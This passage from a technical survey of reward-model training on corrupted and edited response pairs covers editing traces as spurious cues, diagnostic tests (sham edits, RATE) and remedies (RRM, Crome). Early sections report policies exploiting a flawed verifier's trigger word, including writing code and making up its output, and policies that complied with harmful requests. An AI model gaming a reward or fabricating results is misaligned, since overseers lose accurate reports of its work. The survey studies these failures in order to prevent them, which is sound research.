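A reward model's graded scores are also divided by the standard deviation of their group. If the reward model barely responds to the defect, the scores in a group may lie close together, and dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges any differences the editing trace produces.

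### Rare patterns and good company

Whether a pattern spreads depends on more than its frequency. Egashira and colleagues also had their verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy began its answers with it and mostly kept its correct reasoning. Accuracy rose at first, then levelled off below the level reached with an accurate verifier, because nearly every answer now received the full reward. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code that it could not run and made up the output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

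They explain the difference by measuring whether a pattern initially goes with correct answers. If $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain pattern $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that answer $y_i$ would have under a perfect verifier, the pattern's conditional advantage is

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Common patterns tended to cause a collapse if they had a negative value and a plateau if they had a positive one. Rare patterns with a negative value became rarer and did little harm. But rare patterns with a positive value could still spread, because the policy learned them together with the correct answers, so a low starting frequency doesn't guarantee safety.

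This last case may be the most relevant to improvement pairs. A strong editor's habits, such as showing each step or defining terms, may well correlate with better responses in the policy's own output too. The policy would then improve for a while as it adopted them, and the developer would have little reason to suspect the reward. Unlike that verifier, a reward model has no fixed maximum score, so the policy may keep adding more of the trace after doing so stops helping.

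Occasional accurate rewards can limit the damage. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, the plateaus largely disappeared, although the trigger usually still spread. Preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier at every second step.

### When the policy is also the editor

A developer can nearly remove the generator fingerprint by having the policy edit its own responses. But a model that rewrites text on instruction still leaves seams, follows templates and may add material. How these traces affect the policy depends on which response the model rewrote.

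If the policy corrupts its own good responses, the reward model learns to penalise features of the policy's edits. Seams between original and edited text will be rare when the policy answers a question directly, so the penalty seldom applies and natural errors remain. Stock phrases may appear in both edited and direct responses. If they do, the policy loses reward for using them, whether the response is true or false, and learns to avoid them.

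If the policy improves its own weak responses to make the training pairs, whatever it tends to add becomes a target for optimisation. This trace may be fainter than one left by another model, but it could also be easier to exploit because the policy can already produce it. Counting the trace in the policy's ordinary responses before training could show which effect is larger.

A different problem arises if the policy corrupts responses that a person or a stronger model wrote. Every chosen response then comes from the other source, while the rejected ones contain the policy's wording. Since all of the policy's own responses share some of that wording, the reward model can score them higher the less they sound like the policy. Optimisation would then move the policy's style towards that of the other source. Something similar happened in the experiments of Wang and colleagues, where policies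 trained against their own responses often complied with harmful requests.

### Corrupted solutions in a full training run

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) covers most of the steps from corrupting training examples to optimising a policy. Its reward model is a classifier that learns to separate good worked solutions from bad ones. The good examples were expert solutions and policy solutions that reached the expert's answer. The bad examples were corrupted expert solutions and policy solutions that reached a different answer. To corrupt solutions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a program flipped signs and changed or swapped numbers. For medical and general science questions, ChatGPT-5.2 wrote plausible arguments for the wrong options.

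Fanconi and colleagues trained policies with GRPO and continued to update the reward model as the policy changed. In 7 of 9 combinations of model and dataset, the best of three versions of the reward produced a policy that beat ordinary fine-tuning on the expert solutions. Using the reward model to choose among 16 solutions beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain from this selection, 17.4 points, was for a policy that had reached only 38.4 per cent accuracy with GRPO, compared with 70.1 per cent with fine-tuning. They attribute such failures to noisy scores for individual tokens and do not mention editing traces.

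They also checked whether the reward model could locate an error. It placed the error within seven tokens in up to 86.1 per cent of cases, 30.1 points above chance. But a program made these test errors by swapping operators and changing numbers, as in the GSM8K training data, so the result may overstate how well the reward model locates natural errors. The selection results are better evidence because they involve mistakes the policy made.

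A further experiment with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K shows how much the source of the text can matter. The trained policy solved 31 per cent of the problems when solutions were labelled without checking whether the policy's answer matched the expert's, and 56 per cent when solutions with a matching answer were labelled good. The second labelling method puts the policy's own text among both the good and the bad examples, so its style predicts the label less well. It also corrects the labels of right solutions that the first method marked as bad, which could account for some of the gain.

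Adding corrupted solutions left the policy's accuracy at 56 to 58 per cent, but increased the gain from selecting among 16 solutions, which had been 8 points, to between 10 and 18 points, depending on the corruptions. Corruption can therefore help a reward model rank natural errors, at least when the training data already contains them. Fanconi and colleagues did not try corrupted solutions as the only bad examples, as degradation pairs do.

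## Tests that separate the trace from the defect

A reward model could reach a held-out accuracy of 96 per cent by detecting either the defect or traces of the editing. To tell which it detects, a developer has to measure how well the trace alone predicts the label, or find responses that contain one without the other. Several kinds of test do this, and they take anything from a few minutes of computing to a round of human labelling.

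### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that is given too little of each example to do the task, like the hypothesis-only classifiers for SNLI. For corruption pairs, the developer trains three classifiers to pick out the rejected response, one from the lengths of the two responses, one from the first five words of each, and one from how often each word appears. The developer then tests them on pairs made from other originals. On 1,000 test pairs, random guessing will nearly always score between 47 and 53 per cent, so a clearly higher score means that a simple feature predicts the label. The developer still has to check which features the classifiers rely on, because some are part of the defect, such as the shorter length of a response that omits a condition.

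*Judging by the Cover* (2026) ran this kind of audit on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of true and false answers to questions, using six features that cover negation, hedging and length. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports that the audit reached an AUROC of 0.715 on the original benchmark without using the questions, and recommends such audits as an entry check for new datasets. Its own dataset, of responses written at five levels from cold to warm, also had a leak. Seven simple counts identified the level 43.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing.

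A score near chance is harder to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the subsets of RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict the label. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest features on the rejected side were properties such as length and formatting, which a classifier that uses only word counts would miss. In another, the search kept none of 95 candidate features, which *UNMASK* notes could mean either that there is no surface signal or that its features cannot express the signal.

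Some cues also appear only when two parts of the input are combined. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gave an SNLI classifier the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, which let it correctly classify items it got wrong from the hypothesis alone. For instance, if the premise ends in "camera", a hypothesis about a crying boy is probably a contradiction, since children in such captions tend to smile. An editor that often opens by restating the question would leave a similar cue. The restated words differ every time, so word counts of the response would show little, but the overlap between prompt and response would reveal the edit.

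Hiding the prompt can give misleading results with corruption pairs, because a response may be recognizably false without it. A capable language model could reject "Buzz Aldrin stayed in orbit" without seeing the question or relying on any trace of editing. A response-only baseline is therefore informative only if the classifier is too weak to recognize the factual errors.

The developer can also hide the prompt from the reward model itself. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested this on reward models that select among solutions to mathematics problems. Removing or truncating the question lowered results only slightly, in one case by 0.4 points to 66.1 with 16 solutions. Shuffling the questions did more harm, lowering one policy's average to 24.0, below a baseline of 24.8. *Poolwise* (2026) kept the response fixed and varied the prompt instead. Released reward models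 scored the original prompt above randomly chosen ones in 94 to 97 per cent of cases. These results are compatible if the prompt mostly affects whether a response counts as on topic, because all the solutions to one problem are on topic. The two responses in a corruption pair also share a topic, so a reward model may well rank them without using the prompt, which is not a fault if the error is visible in the response.

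A successful baseline does not prove that the reward model uses the same cue. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) separates the claim that part of the input predicts the labels from the claim that a model trained on the whole input relies on that part. Testing the second claim requires counterfactuals, which change one part of an input and keep the rest.

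### Sham edits

A sham edit is such a counterfactual for the trace. The same editor rewrites a response under instructions to leave its quality unchanged. The developer takes sound responses, has the editor make a sham edit and a corrupted version of each, and scores all three. For the Apollo response, the sham edit could be "It is important to note that Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969, while Michael Collins remained in orbit." Suppose the scores are as follows:

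| Version | Editor's wording | Wrong astronaut | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | no | 2.0 |
| Sham edit | yes | no | 0.5 |
| Corrupted | yes | yes | 0.0 |

The corrupted version scores 2.0 below the original, and the sham edit scores 1.5 below it, so the editing accounts for three quarters of the margin and the wrong astronaut for only a quarter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the original has an 88 per cent chance of beating the corrupted version, but the sham edit has only a 62 per cent chance. Scores of single responses are noisy, so the developer should average over a few hundred originals. For improvement pairs, the test starts from a faulty response, and the warning sign is a sham edit that raises the score without correcting anything.

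This calculation requires the sham edit to preserve quality. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase both the chosen and the rejected responses in a test set, with as little overlap in wording as possible. GPT-5 mini flagged only 9 of 400 paraphrases as potentially invalid, and a manual check found that 39 of 40 kept the meaning. The exception was a response to a prompt with only one correct answer, such as the name of a country, so a sham edit should leave names and numbers alone.

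*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) uses a stricter procedure to test language models as judges of scientific claims. For its control group, an editor makes exactly one change to the surface form of a sentence. A second model then checks that both versions assert the same facts and that neither claim is broader than the other. The editor, the checker and the judge come from three different model families, so none of them scores its own output.

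The sham edit must also carry about as much trace as the corruption. A sham edit made under an instruction to minimise overlap, like the one for GPT-4.1, would exaggerate the share due to editing if compared with an entity swap that keeps nearly every word. It is safer to reuse the corruption instruction, change only the part about introducing an error, and compare how many tokens each version changed.

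Even a well-made sham edit doesn't show where the reward model's penalty for the editor's traces came from. The model may have penalised stock phrases before it was trained on any corruption pairs. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, even when the models are separated by training data. A second reward model, trained in the same way but without the corruption pairs, provides a control. If the sham edit lowers the first model's score by 1.5 and the second's by 0.2, on comparable scales, the corruption pairs are responsible for most of the penalty. *DynaCF* uses a related sensitivity score during training to reweight the pairs.

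### RATE and the rewrite of a rewrite

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with a more general version of this problem. They want to know how much an attribute $W$ of a response, such as length or sentiment, affects its reward. Write $y(1)$ for a response with the attribute and $y(0)$ for the same response without it, identical in every other way. The quantity they want is the average treatment effect,

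$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y(1)) - R(x,y(0))\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward. Comparing the average rewards of responses that happen to have the attribute and responses that lack it would not measure this, because the two groups may differ in other ways. When Reber and colleagues tested leading reward models, that naive comparison gave much larger effects for length than their own method did. They suggest that reported length bias may largely be an artefact of naive evaluation.

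A language model can instead rewrite each response to add or remove the attribute, but it will change other things too. Let $\mathrm{Re}(y,w)$ be the rewrite that sets the attribute to $w$. The rewrite error is

$$\epsilon_w = R(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,w)) - R(x,y(w))$$

Nobody can measure this error directly, because that would require the perfect counterfactual $y(w)$, which the rewriter failed to produce. Comparing an original with its rewrite puts the whole error into the estimate, because only the rewrite contains it. An ordinary corruption pair has the same problem.

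Reber and colleagues have the language model rewrite its own rewrite, back to the original value of the attribute, and then compare the two rewrites with each other. For a response that starts with the attribute, the difference is

$$\delta = R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

and for a response that starts without it,

$$\delta = R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

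The RATE estimate is the average of $\delta$ over all responses. If the rewriter corrects typos every time, neither text in the comparison has typos, so the correction does not affect the estimate.

The proof that this works needs two assumptions. Let $Z$ stand for the features that the rewriter never touches, such as the topic, and $\xi$ for those it may change by accident. The first assumption is that the accidental features of a rewrite follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is adding the attribute or removing it. The second is that their effect on the reward is additive:

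$$R = R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z) + R_\xi(x,\xi)$$

The expected value of $\delta$ is then

$$\big(R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big) - \big(R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z) + \mathbb{E}[R_\xi]\big)$$

and the two $\mathbb{E}[R_\xi]$ terms cancel, which leaves the effect of the attribute. With bounded rewards and independently sampled responses, the estimate is unbiased and its error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Reber and colleagues present these as sufficient conditions, meant to show that the method can work at all.

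Reber and colleagues tested the double-rewrite estimate on an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. To create a misleading correlation, they added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review, with typos in 30 per cent of its words, scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When that version was rewritten to start with a vowel again, it still had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives the initial vowel an effect of −2.0, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative as they added more typos, and only the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

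A second experiment measured the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, which should also be close to zero. A single rewrite did nearly as well as two, though its estimate drifted as the correlation between length and positive sentiment grew stronger. So the second rewrite helps most when the originals have some feature that the rewriter consistently changes.

To apply RATE to corruption, the developer treats the defect as the attribute. The editor corrupts a sound response and then repairs the corrupted version. The difference in reward between the repaired and corrupted versions estimates the effect of the defect, and the repaired version serves as a sham edit.

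The first assumption is doubtful here. If adding an error leaves traces worth $t_{\mathrm{add}}$ on average and removing one leaves traces worth $t_{\mathrm{rem}}$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] = \text{effect of the defect} + t_{\mathrm{add}} - t_{\mathrm{rem}}$$

An editor can add an error by changing one name, but models that repair code often add checks nobody requested. If the reward model gives longer code higher scores, the repaired version will score higher for being longer, and the developer will overestimate the reward model's sensitivity to the defect. Seams cause a similar error. Repairing a false name also removes any contradiction between it and the surrounding text, so only the corrupted version has the seam, and RATE counts the seam's effect as part of the defect's.

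The repair may also fail to restore the meaning. In one of Reber and colleagues' sentiment examples, a list of vegetables went from "popular choices" to "unpopular choices" and then to "unique and exciting options!", which is positive again but makes a different claim. An editor undoing an error should therefore receive the exact change to reverse. The developer can also apply a sham edit twice to a sound response. If the second pass changes the score as much as the first, the traces are accumulating instead of cancelling.

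Additivity could also fail, for example if the reward model penalises a stock phrase more heavily before a false statement than before a true one. To check, the developer needs natural errors with and without a sham edit. If additivity holds, the defect should lower the reward by the same amount in both cases.

### A change of editor

For this test, a second editor corrupts held-out originals in the same ways as the first, and the developer compares the reward model's accuracy on the two editors' sets. A large fall suggests that the model learned something specific to the first editor, but the second editor may simply have made subtler errors. To check, the developer can train another reward model on the second editor's pairs and test both models on both sets. If each model does well on its own editor's set and badly on the other, subtler errors cannot explain the fall. The second editor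 should not be the reward model's own base model, because the bias Malik and colleagues found could raise the scores of its corrupted responses.

A harsher version of the test changes the method of corruption. *FormalRx* (2026) checks whether a formal statement matches the mathematics it came from. A checker trained on errors made by rule, such as altered constants and exponents, had a precision of 0.968 but a recall of 0.053, so it missed almost all the cases it should have found. Its combined F1 score was 0.100, compared with 0.881 for a checker trained on errors from a taxonomy of semantic mistakes. The gap shows how narrow the rule-made errors were, but it could come from kinds of error missing from the training data as easily as from a trace.

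A detector whose accuracy holds when the editing model changes may still rely on traces that the editors share. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors to find unsupported claims that Qwen3-32B had inserted into human-written scientific peer reviews. On claims inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the detectors' F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. This is good evidence that they did not rely on traces specific to Qwen. But all three editors followed the same taxonomy and protocol and put machine-written sentences among human ones, so a detector of machine-written sentences could also have passed this test.

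*A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) draws too strong a conclusion from a similar result. Its detector, trained on text from a GPT model, had an F1 of 0.277 on that model's text, 0.32 to 0.38 on text from three other models, and 0.23 on text from Gemini. The paper concludes that the signal does not depend on the generator, but the same would be true of a habit that many language models share. The higher scores on other models' text also suggest that the test sets differed in difficulty.

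### Pairs without the known cue

Once a baseline has revealed a cue, the developer can measure accuracy on the held-out pairs in which the cue is absent or favours the wrong response, as Eslamloo and Roy did with the Java repairs that added no tokens. A reward model that cannot recognise the defect will score about 50 per cent where the cue is absent. Pairs in which the cue favours the wrong response are more useful, because a model that scores well below 50 per cent on them must be using the cue or something closely associated with it.

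Removing one cue, such as length, can leave a stronger one in place. *Style over Substance* (2026) audited human preferences between descriptions of emotion written by seven systems, which won between 32 and 79 per cent of their comparisons. A rule that always picks the system with the better record in the training data agreed with the human label on 66 per cent of pairs. On pairs matched for length, the rule still did as well as trained judges with 7 billion parameters. The audit therefore also looked at pairs in which people had preferred the system with the poorer record.

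*Judging by the Cover* removed the most predictable pairs from TruthfulQA until its six features barely predicted which answer was true. Their AUROC was 0.580 with 588 pairs left and 0.528 with 476. It also had a language model write new pairs in which the false answer has the hedging, negation and length typical of true ones. These pairs set the cues directly against the truth, but the model that writes them may leave new traces.

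Small samples often limit this test. At an accuracy of 60 per cent, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 pairs and 5 points with 400. A low score does not necessarily mean that the reward model learned the trace, since an edit that leaves little trace may also have introduced a subtler defect. Even a high score rules out reliance only on the cues that the developer thought to remove.

### Labelled errors from the current policy

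The most direct test compares unedited responses, so the reward model cannot rank them by traces of editing. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the current policy, has annotators mark which ones contain the defect, and pairs sound responses with defective ones for the same prompt.

The number of prompts and labels needed depends on how often the policy makes the mistake. If 20 per cent of responses are defective, four samples per prompt will include both defective and sound responses about 59 per cent of the time. Collecting 200 pairs from different prompts then takes about 340 prompts and 1,360 labels. At a defect rate of 2 per cent, it takes about 2,600 prompts and 10,300 labels. Errors tend to cluster on hard prompts, which raises both figures. The developer also has to repeat the work once training has changed the policy substantially.

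Lin and colleagues ran such a test on 1,161 real reviews, in which annotators found 20 genuine errors. A detector trained only on synthetic errors caught all 20, but it also raised false alarms at a rate of 22.1 per cent, or about 250 reviews if each error was in a different one. Flagging reviews at random at that rate would have caught four or five errors, so the detector had learned something that carries over to real errors. With only 20 cases, though, its true detection rate could be as low as 83 per cent.

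This result is much better than the fall from 94 to 8 per cent that Wu and colleagues found on Sudoku. But humans made the errors in the reviews, and the detector could compare each review with the paper. Wu and colleagues also did not count corrections of steps that were already right. Ranking pairs avoids this problem, because a reward model gains nothing by giving every response a low score.

Low accuracy on natural errors shows that the reward model is failing but not why. The errors may be too difficult for it, or the training pairs may not include errors of that kind.

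### Which tests to run first

Partial-input baselines come first because they need only the existing pairs. If they reveal a cue, the developer can measure accuracy on the pairs without it by sorting the scores again. Sham edits and double rewrites are cheap. Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 reviews twice, so 500 responses of similar length would cost little more than a dollar, and checking the rewrites would be the main expense. Changing the editor requires a new set of corruptions and, for the full comparison, another training run. Natural errors usually cost the most, but if a program or an answer key can label them, as in much of mathematics, the developer should start with them.

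Clean results from the cheaper tests do not make natural errors unnecessary, since a reward model can pass all of them and still miss what the policy gets wrong. To establish that it relies on the trace, the best combination is to make sham edits of the labelled natural pairs, so that every error appears both with and without the editor's wording. If the effects in the Apollo example are additive, the scores would be:

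| Response | Unedited | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Natural error | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The unedited sound response scores 0.5 higher than the unedited error, which gives it a 62 per cent chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry model. That chance rises to 88 per cent when only the error has the editor's wording and falls to 27 per cent when only the sound response has it, so the reward model then usually prefers the error. The error is the same in all three comparisons, so its difficulty cannot explain the differences. If the checks confirm that the sham edits preserved quality, and a reward model trained without the corruption pairs does not show the same pattern, the remaining explanation is that those pairs taught the model to penalise the trace.

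## Ways to stop the trace from predicting the label

A remedy works on the Apollo pair if the reward model learns to score Collins above Aldrin without also learning to score plain wording above "It is important to note that". Developers can change how they make the pairs, or keep imperfect pairs and change the training. Even a partial remedy can help a good deal. In the two-feature reward, the trace contributes $s^2$ times as much to the margin as the defect, so reducing the trace's strength $s$ from 3 to 1 turns a 9-to-1 split into an even one.

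### The same editor on both sides

The simplest change is to drop the original and pair the corrupted version with a sham edit. The two Apollo responses then differ only in the name, so their shared wording doesn't affect the margin.

This removes the generator fingerprint, the silent corrections and most formatting differences, but leaves the traces that come from adding an error, such as seams and templates.

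The developer has to pay for a second edit of each response and check that the sham edit preserved its quality. A less visible drawback is that such pairs provide no gradient for the weight on the editor's wording, so a reward model that already penalizes stock phrases will continue to penalize them.

To correct an existing dislike, the developer can keep the ordinary corruption pairs and add ties between each original and its sham edit. A tie is a pair labelled as equally good. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, the usual loss for a tie is

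$$\ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

which is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 2.51 at a difference of 5. The gradient of a corruption pair fades as its margin grows, but a tie pulls harder the further apart the scores are. If the two-feature reward trains on one such tie for every corruption pair, the trace contributes only about 0.03 to a margin of 5, compared with 4.5 without the ties.

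### Letting the policy write both responses

If the developer samples both responses from the policy, there is no editing trace. Sun and colleagues found almost nothing that distinguishes two samples from one model, and in *More is Less* the policies trained on self-generated pairs complied with the fewest harmful requests. The Apollo pair would be one sample that names Collins and one that names Aldrin. Their wording would also differ, but across many pairs these differences would not predict the label unless the policy writes differently when it is wrong.

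A reward model can be trained on errors the policy makes on its own instead of errors inserted by editing. These errors may still carry a cue, such as invented exact figures, and the reward model could learn it, but the cue would at least be present in the errors it has to score in use. The main drawback is that someone has to find and label the errors, which corruption was supposed to make unnecessary.

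Asking the policy for a deliberately wrong answer avoids the labelling, but the policy may then make mistakes it would never make unprompted. A compromise is to create the rejected response by cutting the Apollo response just before "Michael Collins", inserting "Buzz Aldrin" and letting the policy write the rest. For the chosen response, the developer cuts at the same place, keeps "Michael Collins" and lets the policy continue. The policy will probably keep writing about whichever astronaut is named, so the text after the name will be consistent with it.

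The policy may still assign the inserted name a low probability, and a reward model built on the same weights could detect this. Choosing wrong names with fairly high probability under the policy would make the errors more like natural ones. The developer would also have to discard continuations that correct the error. No experiment described here has tested this design.

### More editors and more instructions

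Suppose one editor opens with "It is important to note that", another adds a closing summary and a third turns sentences into bullet points. If $K$ editors each make an equal share of the pairs, and each leaves a separate trace of strength $s$, every trace receives gradient from only $1/K$ of the data, while the defect receives it from all of the data. The trace then contributes

$$\frac{s^2}{K}$$

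times as much to the margin as the defect. With $s = 3$, it takes nine editors to make the two contributions equal.

Even this is optimistic, because language models share many habits. Any editor also replaces some of the policy's wording with its own, so a reward model could learn to give a lower score to whichever response sounds less like the policy. Varying the instructions works better against templates. If an editor must choose among a dozen plausible astronauts or software libraries, no single name will mark the rejected response. The extra work is mostly checking, since each editor and each instruction can fail in its own way.

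### Degradations and upgrades together

In an upgrade, the editor improves a faulty response, so the trace appears in the chosen response. If the Apollo data contains one upgrade and one degradation, the stock phrase appears once in a chosen response and once in a rejected one.

In the two-feature reward, the margin is $b + sa$ for a degradation and $b - sa$ for an upgrade. With equal numbers of each, the updates to $a$ cancel, so $a$ stays at zero and only the defect's weight grows. The balance need not be exact. If a share $p$ of the pairs are degradations, the trace's contribution settles at about

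$$sa = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

once the defect's weight is large. At 90 per cent degradations this is 1.1, while the defect's contribution keeps growing.

The cancellation works only if both kinds of edit leave the same trace. An editor that repairs code often adds checks, while one that breaks code may delete them. If the traces have nothing in common, each appears in half of the pairs and still outweighs the defect by 4.5 to 1. Upgrades also need faulty responses to start from and an editor that can fix them.

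The following table compares these designs for a reward trained to a margin of 5, with $s = 3$ and the same score noise as before.

| Training pairs | Trace's contribution | Defect's contribution | Natural errors ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degradations only | 4.5 | 0.5 | 69% |
| Degradations and upgrades, unrelated traces | 4.1 | 0.9 | 82% |
| Degradations by three editors, unrelated traces | 3.75 | 1.25 | 89% |
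| Same editor on both sides, a third of the trace left | 2.5 | 2.5 | 99% |
| Degradations and upgrades, same trace | 0 | 5 | over 99% |
| Degradations, plus ties between originals and sham edits | 0.03 | 4.97 | over 99% |

These are results for an idealised linear reward, so they show how the designs work and not what accuracy to expect.

### Removing pairs that a simple classifier can solve

The developer can also train a word-count classifier on some of the pairs, apply it to the rest, and delete those it ranks correctly with high confidence. This would delete the Apollo pair with the stock phrase but keep a pair in which the editor changed only the name.

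Filtering out pairs whose label a classifier can predict from the trace removes only the cues that classifier can detect, which is why adversarial filtering with small classifiers left SWAG easy for BERT. Filtering can also remove most of the data. If the trace reveals the label in 90 per cent of 10,000 pairs, about 1,000 remain. The remaining pairs are also not typical. When an editor returns a response almost unchanged, it leaves little trace and perhaps no error, so the pair may pass the filter with a wrong label.

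### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, builds new training pairs from existing responses, so it needs no editor. For each training example, they pick two others at random, which gives two responses written for the prompt and four written for other prompts. They label a response written for the prompt as better than one written for another prompt, even if it was the rejected response in its own pair. They label two responses written for other prompts as a tie. This produces eight new pairs and six ties for every original pair.

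Suppose the other two prompts ask about sourdough bread and French verbs, and the same editor made the worse response in all three pairs by corrupting the better one. Under the Apollo question, the corrupted Apollo response now beats a sound bread recipe. Of the eight new pairs, two have the editor's wording only in the winner and two have it only in the loser, so the wording no longer predicts the label. But the topic predicts it perfectly. Once the reward model recognises the topic, it separates these pairs by wide margins and learns little else from them.

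The ties should help more, since four of the six set a response with the editor's wording against one without it. However, the response with the wording also has the defect, so the tie pushes against both. Consider a reward that ignores trace and defect unless the response is on topic:

$$r(x,y) = g(x,y)\,\big[c - a\,t(y) - b\,f(y)\big]$$

where $g$ is 1 for a response on the right topic and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a bonus for being on topic. Every choice of $a$ and $b$ with $sa + b = 5$ has exactly the same loss on the original pair, the eight new pairs and the six ties. A reward model that detects only the stock phrase therefore fits the extended data as well as one that detects only the wrong astronaut.

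Liu and colleagues argue that their extra data removes the influence of artefacts, which they define as features that depend on the two responses and not on the prompt. This definition fits length and bold type, but it does not separate the trace of editing from a factual error, because a reader can also recognise a false claim, such as Aldrin staying in orbit, without seeing the prompt.

The test of RRM used a pairwise model based on Gemma-2-9b-it and 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets. An ordinary reward model scored a random half of the new examples, and only those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2 were kept. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.61 to 84.15 per cent. The gain came from the harder chat pairs (51.54 to 65.57 per cent) and safety (78.54 to 83.90 per cent).

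Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning pairs fell from 94.58 to 90.62 per cent. These pairs contain single logical errors, which makes them the part of the benchmark most like a small corruption edit. Liu and colleagues suggest that artefacts affect mathematics and code less, which could explain why accuracy did not improve but not why it fell.

With DPO, training policies with the new reward model raised their length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.46 to 52.49 per cent. The rate was still 51.73 per cent when the team left out the ties, so most of the benefit came from the pairs that teach relevance. The extended training set was also more than three times as large as the original.

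### How Crome edits responses

Crome, by Srivastava and colleagues, is the closest of these methods to a corruption pipeline. They started with about 60,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. For each prompt, they used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy or completeness, and to list what would raise or lower each one. The model then degraded the chosen response and improved the rejected one, changing one quality at a time, with instructions to preserve everything else. They used another prompt to check that each edit had significantly changed the intended quality and nothing else.

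In one example, the task was to make a table with two potential causes of global warming. The editor degraded accuracy by writing that greenhouse gases "make the sky brighter", and degraded completeness by leaving the descriptions in the table empty. Both defects are clear, and in both cases much of the surrounding text stayed the same.

The upgrades show how hard it is to isolate a change. The rejected response ended by referring the reader to "Table 1", but it contained no table with that label. All five upgrades dropped that line, including the accuracy upgrade, whose added detail about the greenhouse effect was unrelated to it. The checking prompt still passed that upgrade. The completeness upgrade also gained a closing note that begins with "It is important to note that", the same phrase as in the Apollo example.

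### Crome's ties and loss

Srivastava and colleagues also place two responses under an unrelated question and label them a tie. In one example, two answers about the themes of a seventeenth-century play appear under a question about the serial connections RS232 and RS485. The responses come from both the edited and the original pairs, so the ties include whatever the editor changed by accident.

The reward model trains on everything together. With $\Delta_{wl}$ for the margin of an ordinary pair and $\Delta_{12}$ for the score difference in a tie, the loss adds the tie loss $\ell_{\text{tie}}$ to the usual one:

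$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log\sigma(\Delta_{wl}) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{ties}} \ell_{\text{tie}}(\Delta_{12})$$

The pairs include the original preferences, the degradations and the upgrades. The experiments used $\lambda = 1$. The printed formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward unequal scores in a tie, but the accompanying explanation makes clear that the term should penalise them.

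When the Apollo pair is labelled a tie under a question about serial connections, neither version should score higher. The reward model can learn this by giving less weight to the stock phrase. But it can also learn to ignore all differences between off-topic responses and still penalise the phrase under the Apollo question, as the formula with $g$ does. The upgrades protect better against this because they put the editor's wording in the preferred response of an on-topic pair. Crome generates one upgrade for each degradation, although later filtering can make the numbers unequal.

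### Hard pairs and wrong labels

Crome generates about 20 new examples for each original pair, and checking and filtering reduce these to about 2.5. The filter uses a baseline reward model trained only on the original preferences. It keeps an edited pair if the baseline gives the chosen response less than an 80 per cent chance of winning. It keeps a tie if the baseline gives either response more than a 70 per cent chance of winning.

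Filtering with the baseline does not remove pairs whose label can be predicted from the trace, because the baseline was never trained on the editor's output. If it gives the original Apollo response a 60 per cent chance of being preferred, the pair stays in the data with its stock phrase. A filter that removes such pairs has to be trained on other pairs by the same editor.

The filter also raises the share of wrong labels. When a corruption fails, the two responses are equally good, so an unbiased baseline gives each a near 50 per cent chance of being the better one, and the filter keeps the pair. Suppose 8 per cent of corruptions fail, close to the rate annotators found for hard prompts in the pipeline of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, and the filter removes the 80 per cent of valid pairs that the baseline gets confidently right. Out of 100 pairs, the filter keeps all 8 failures and about 18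 valid pairs, so about 30 per cent of the remaining pairs have a wrong label.

Crome's checking prompt should catch some failures before this stage. But a language model may miss the same subtle problems when checking an edit as when making one. A developer who uses such a filter should therefore have annotators examine a sample of the pairs it kept, since an error rate measured before filtering can be far too low.

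### Crome's results

Srivastava and colleagues trained three reward models from Gemma-2-9B-IT: one on the original pairs, one with RRM's extra data and one with Crome's. They tested the models on RewardBench and on their own reconstruction of reWordBench, which applies changes such as paraphrases, typos and added quotation marks to RewardBench examples.

| Test, accuracy in per cent | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
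|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, pairwise model | 81.22 | 82.54 | 87.84 |
| RewardBench, Bradley-Terry model | 79.14 | 83.46 | 85.46 |
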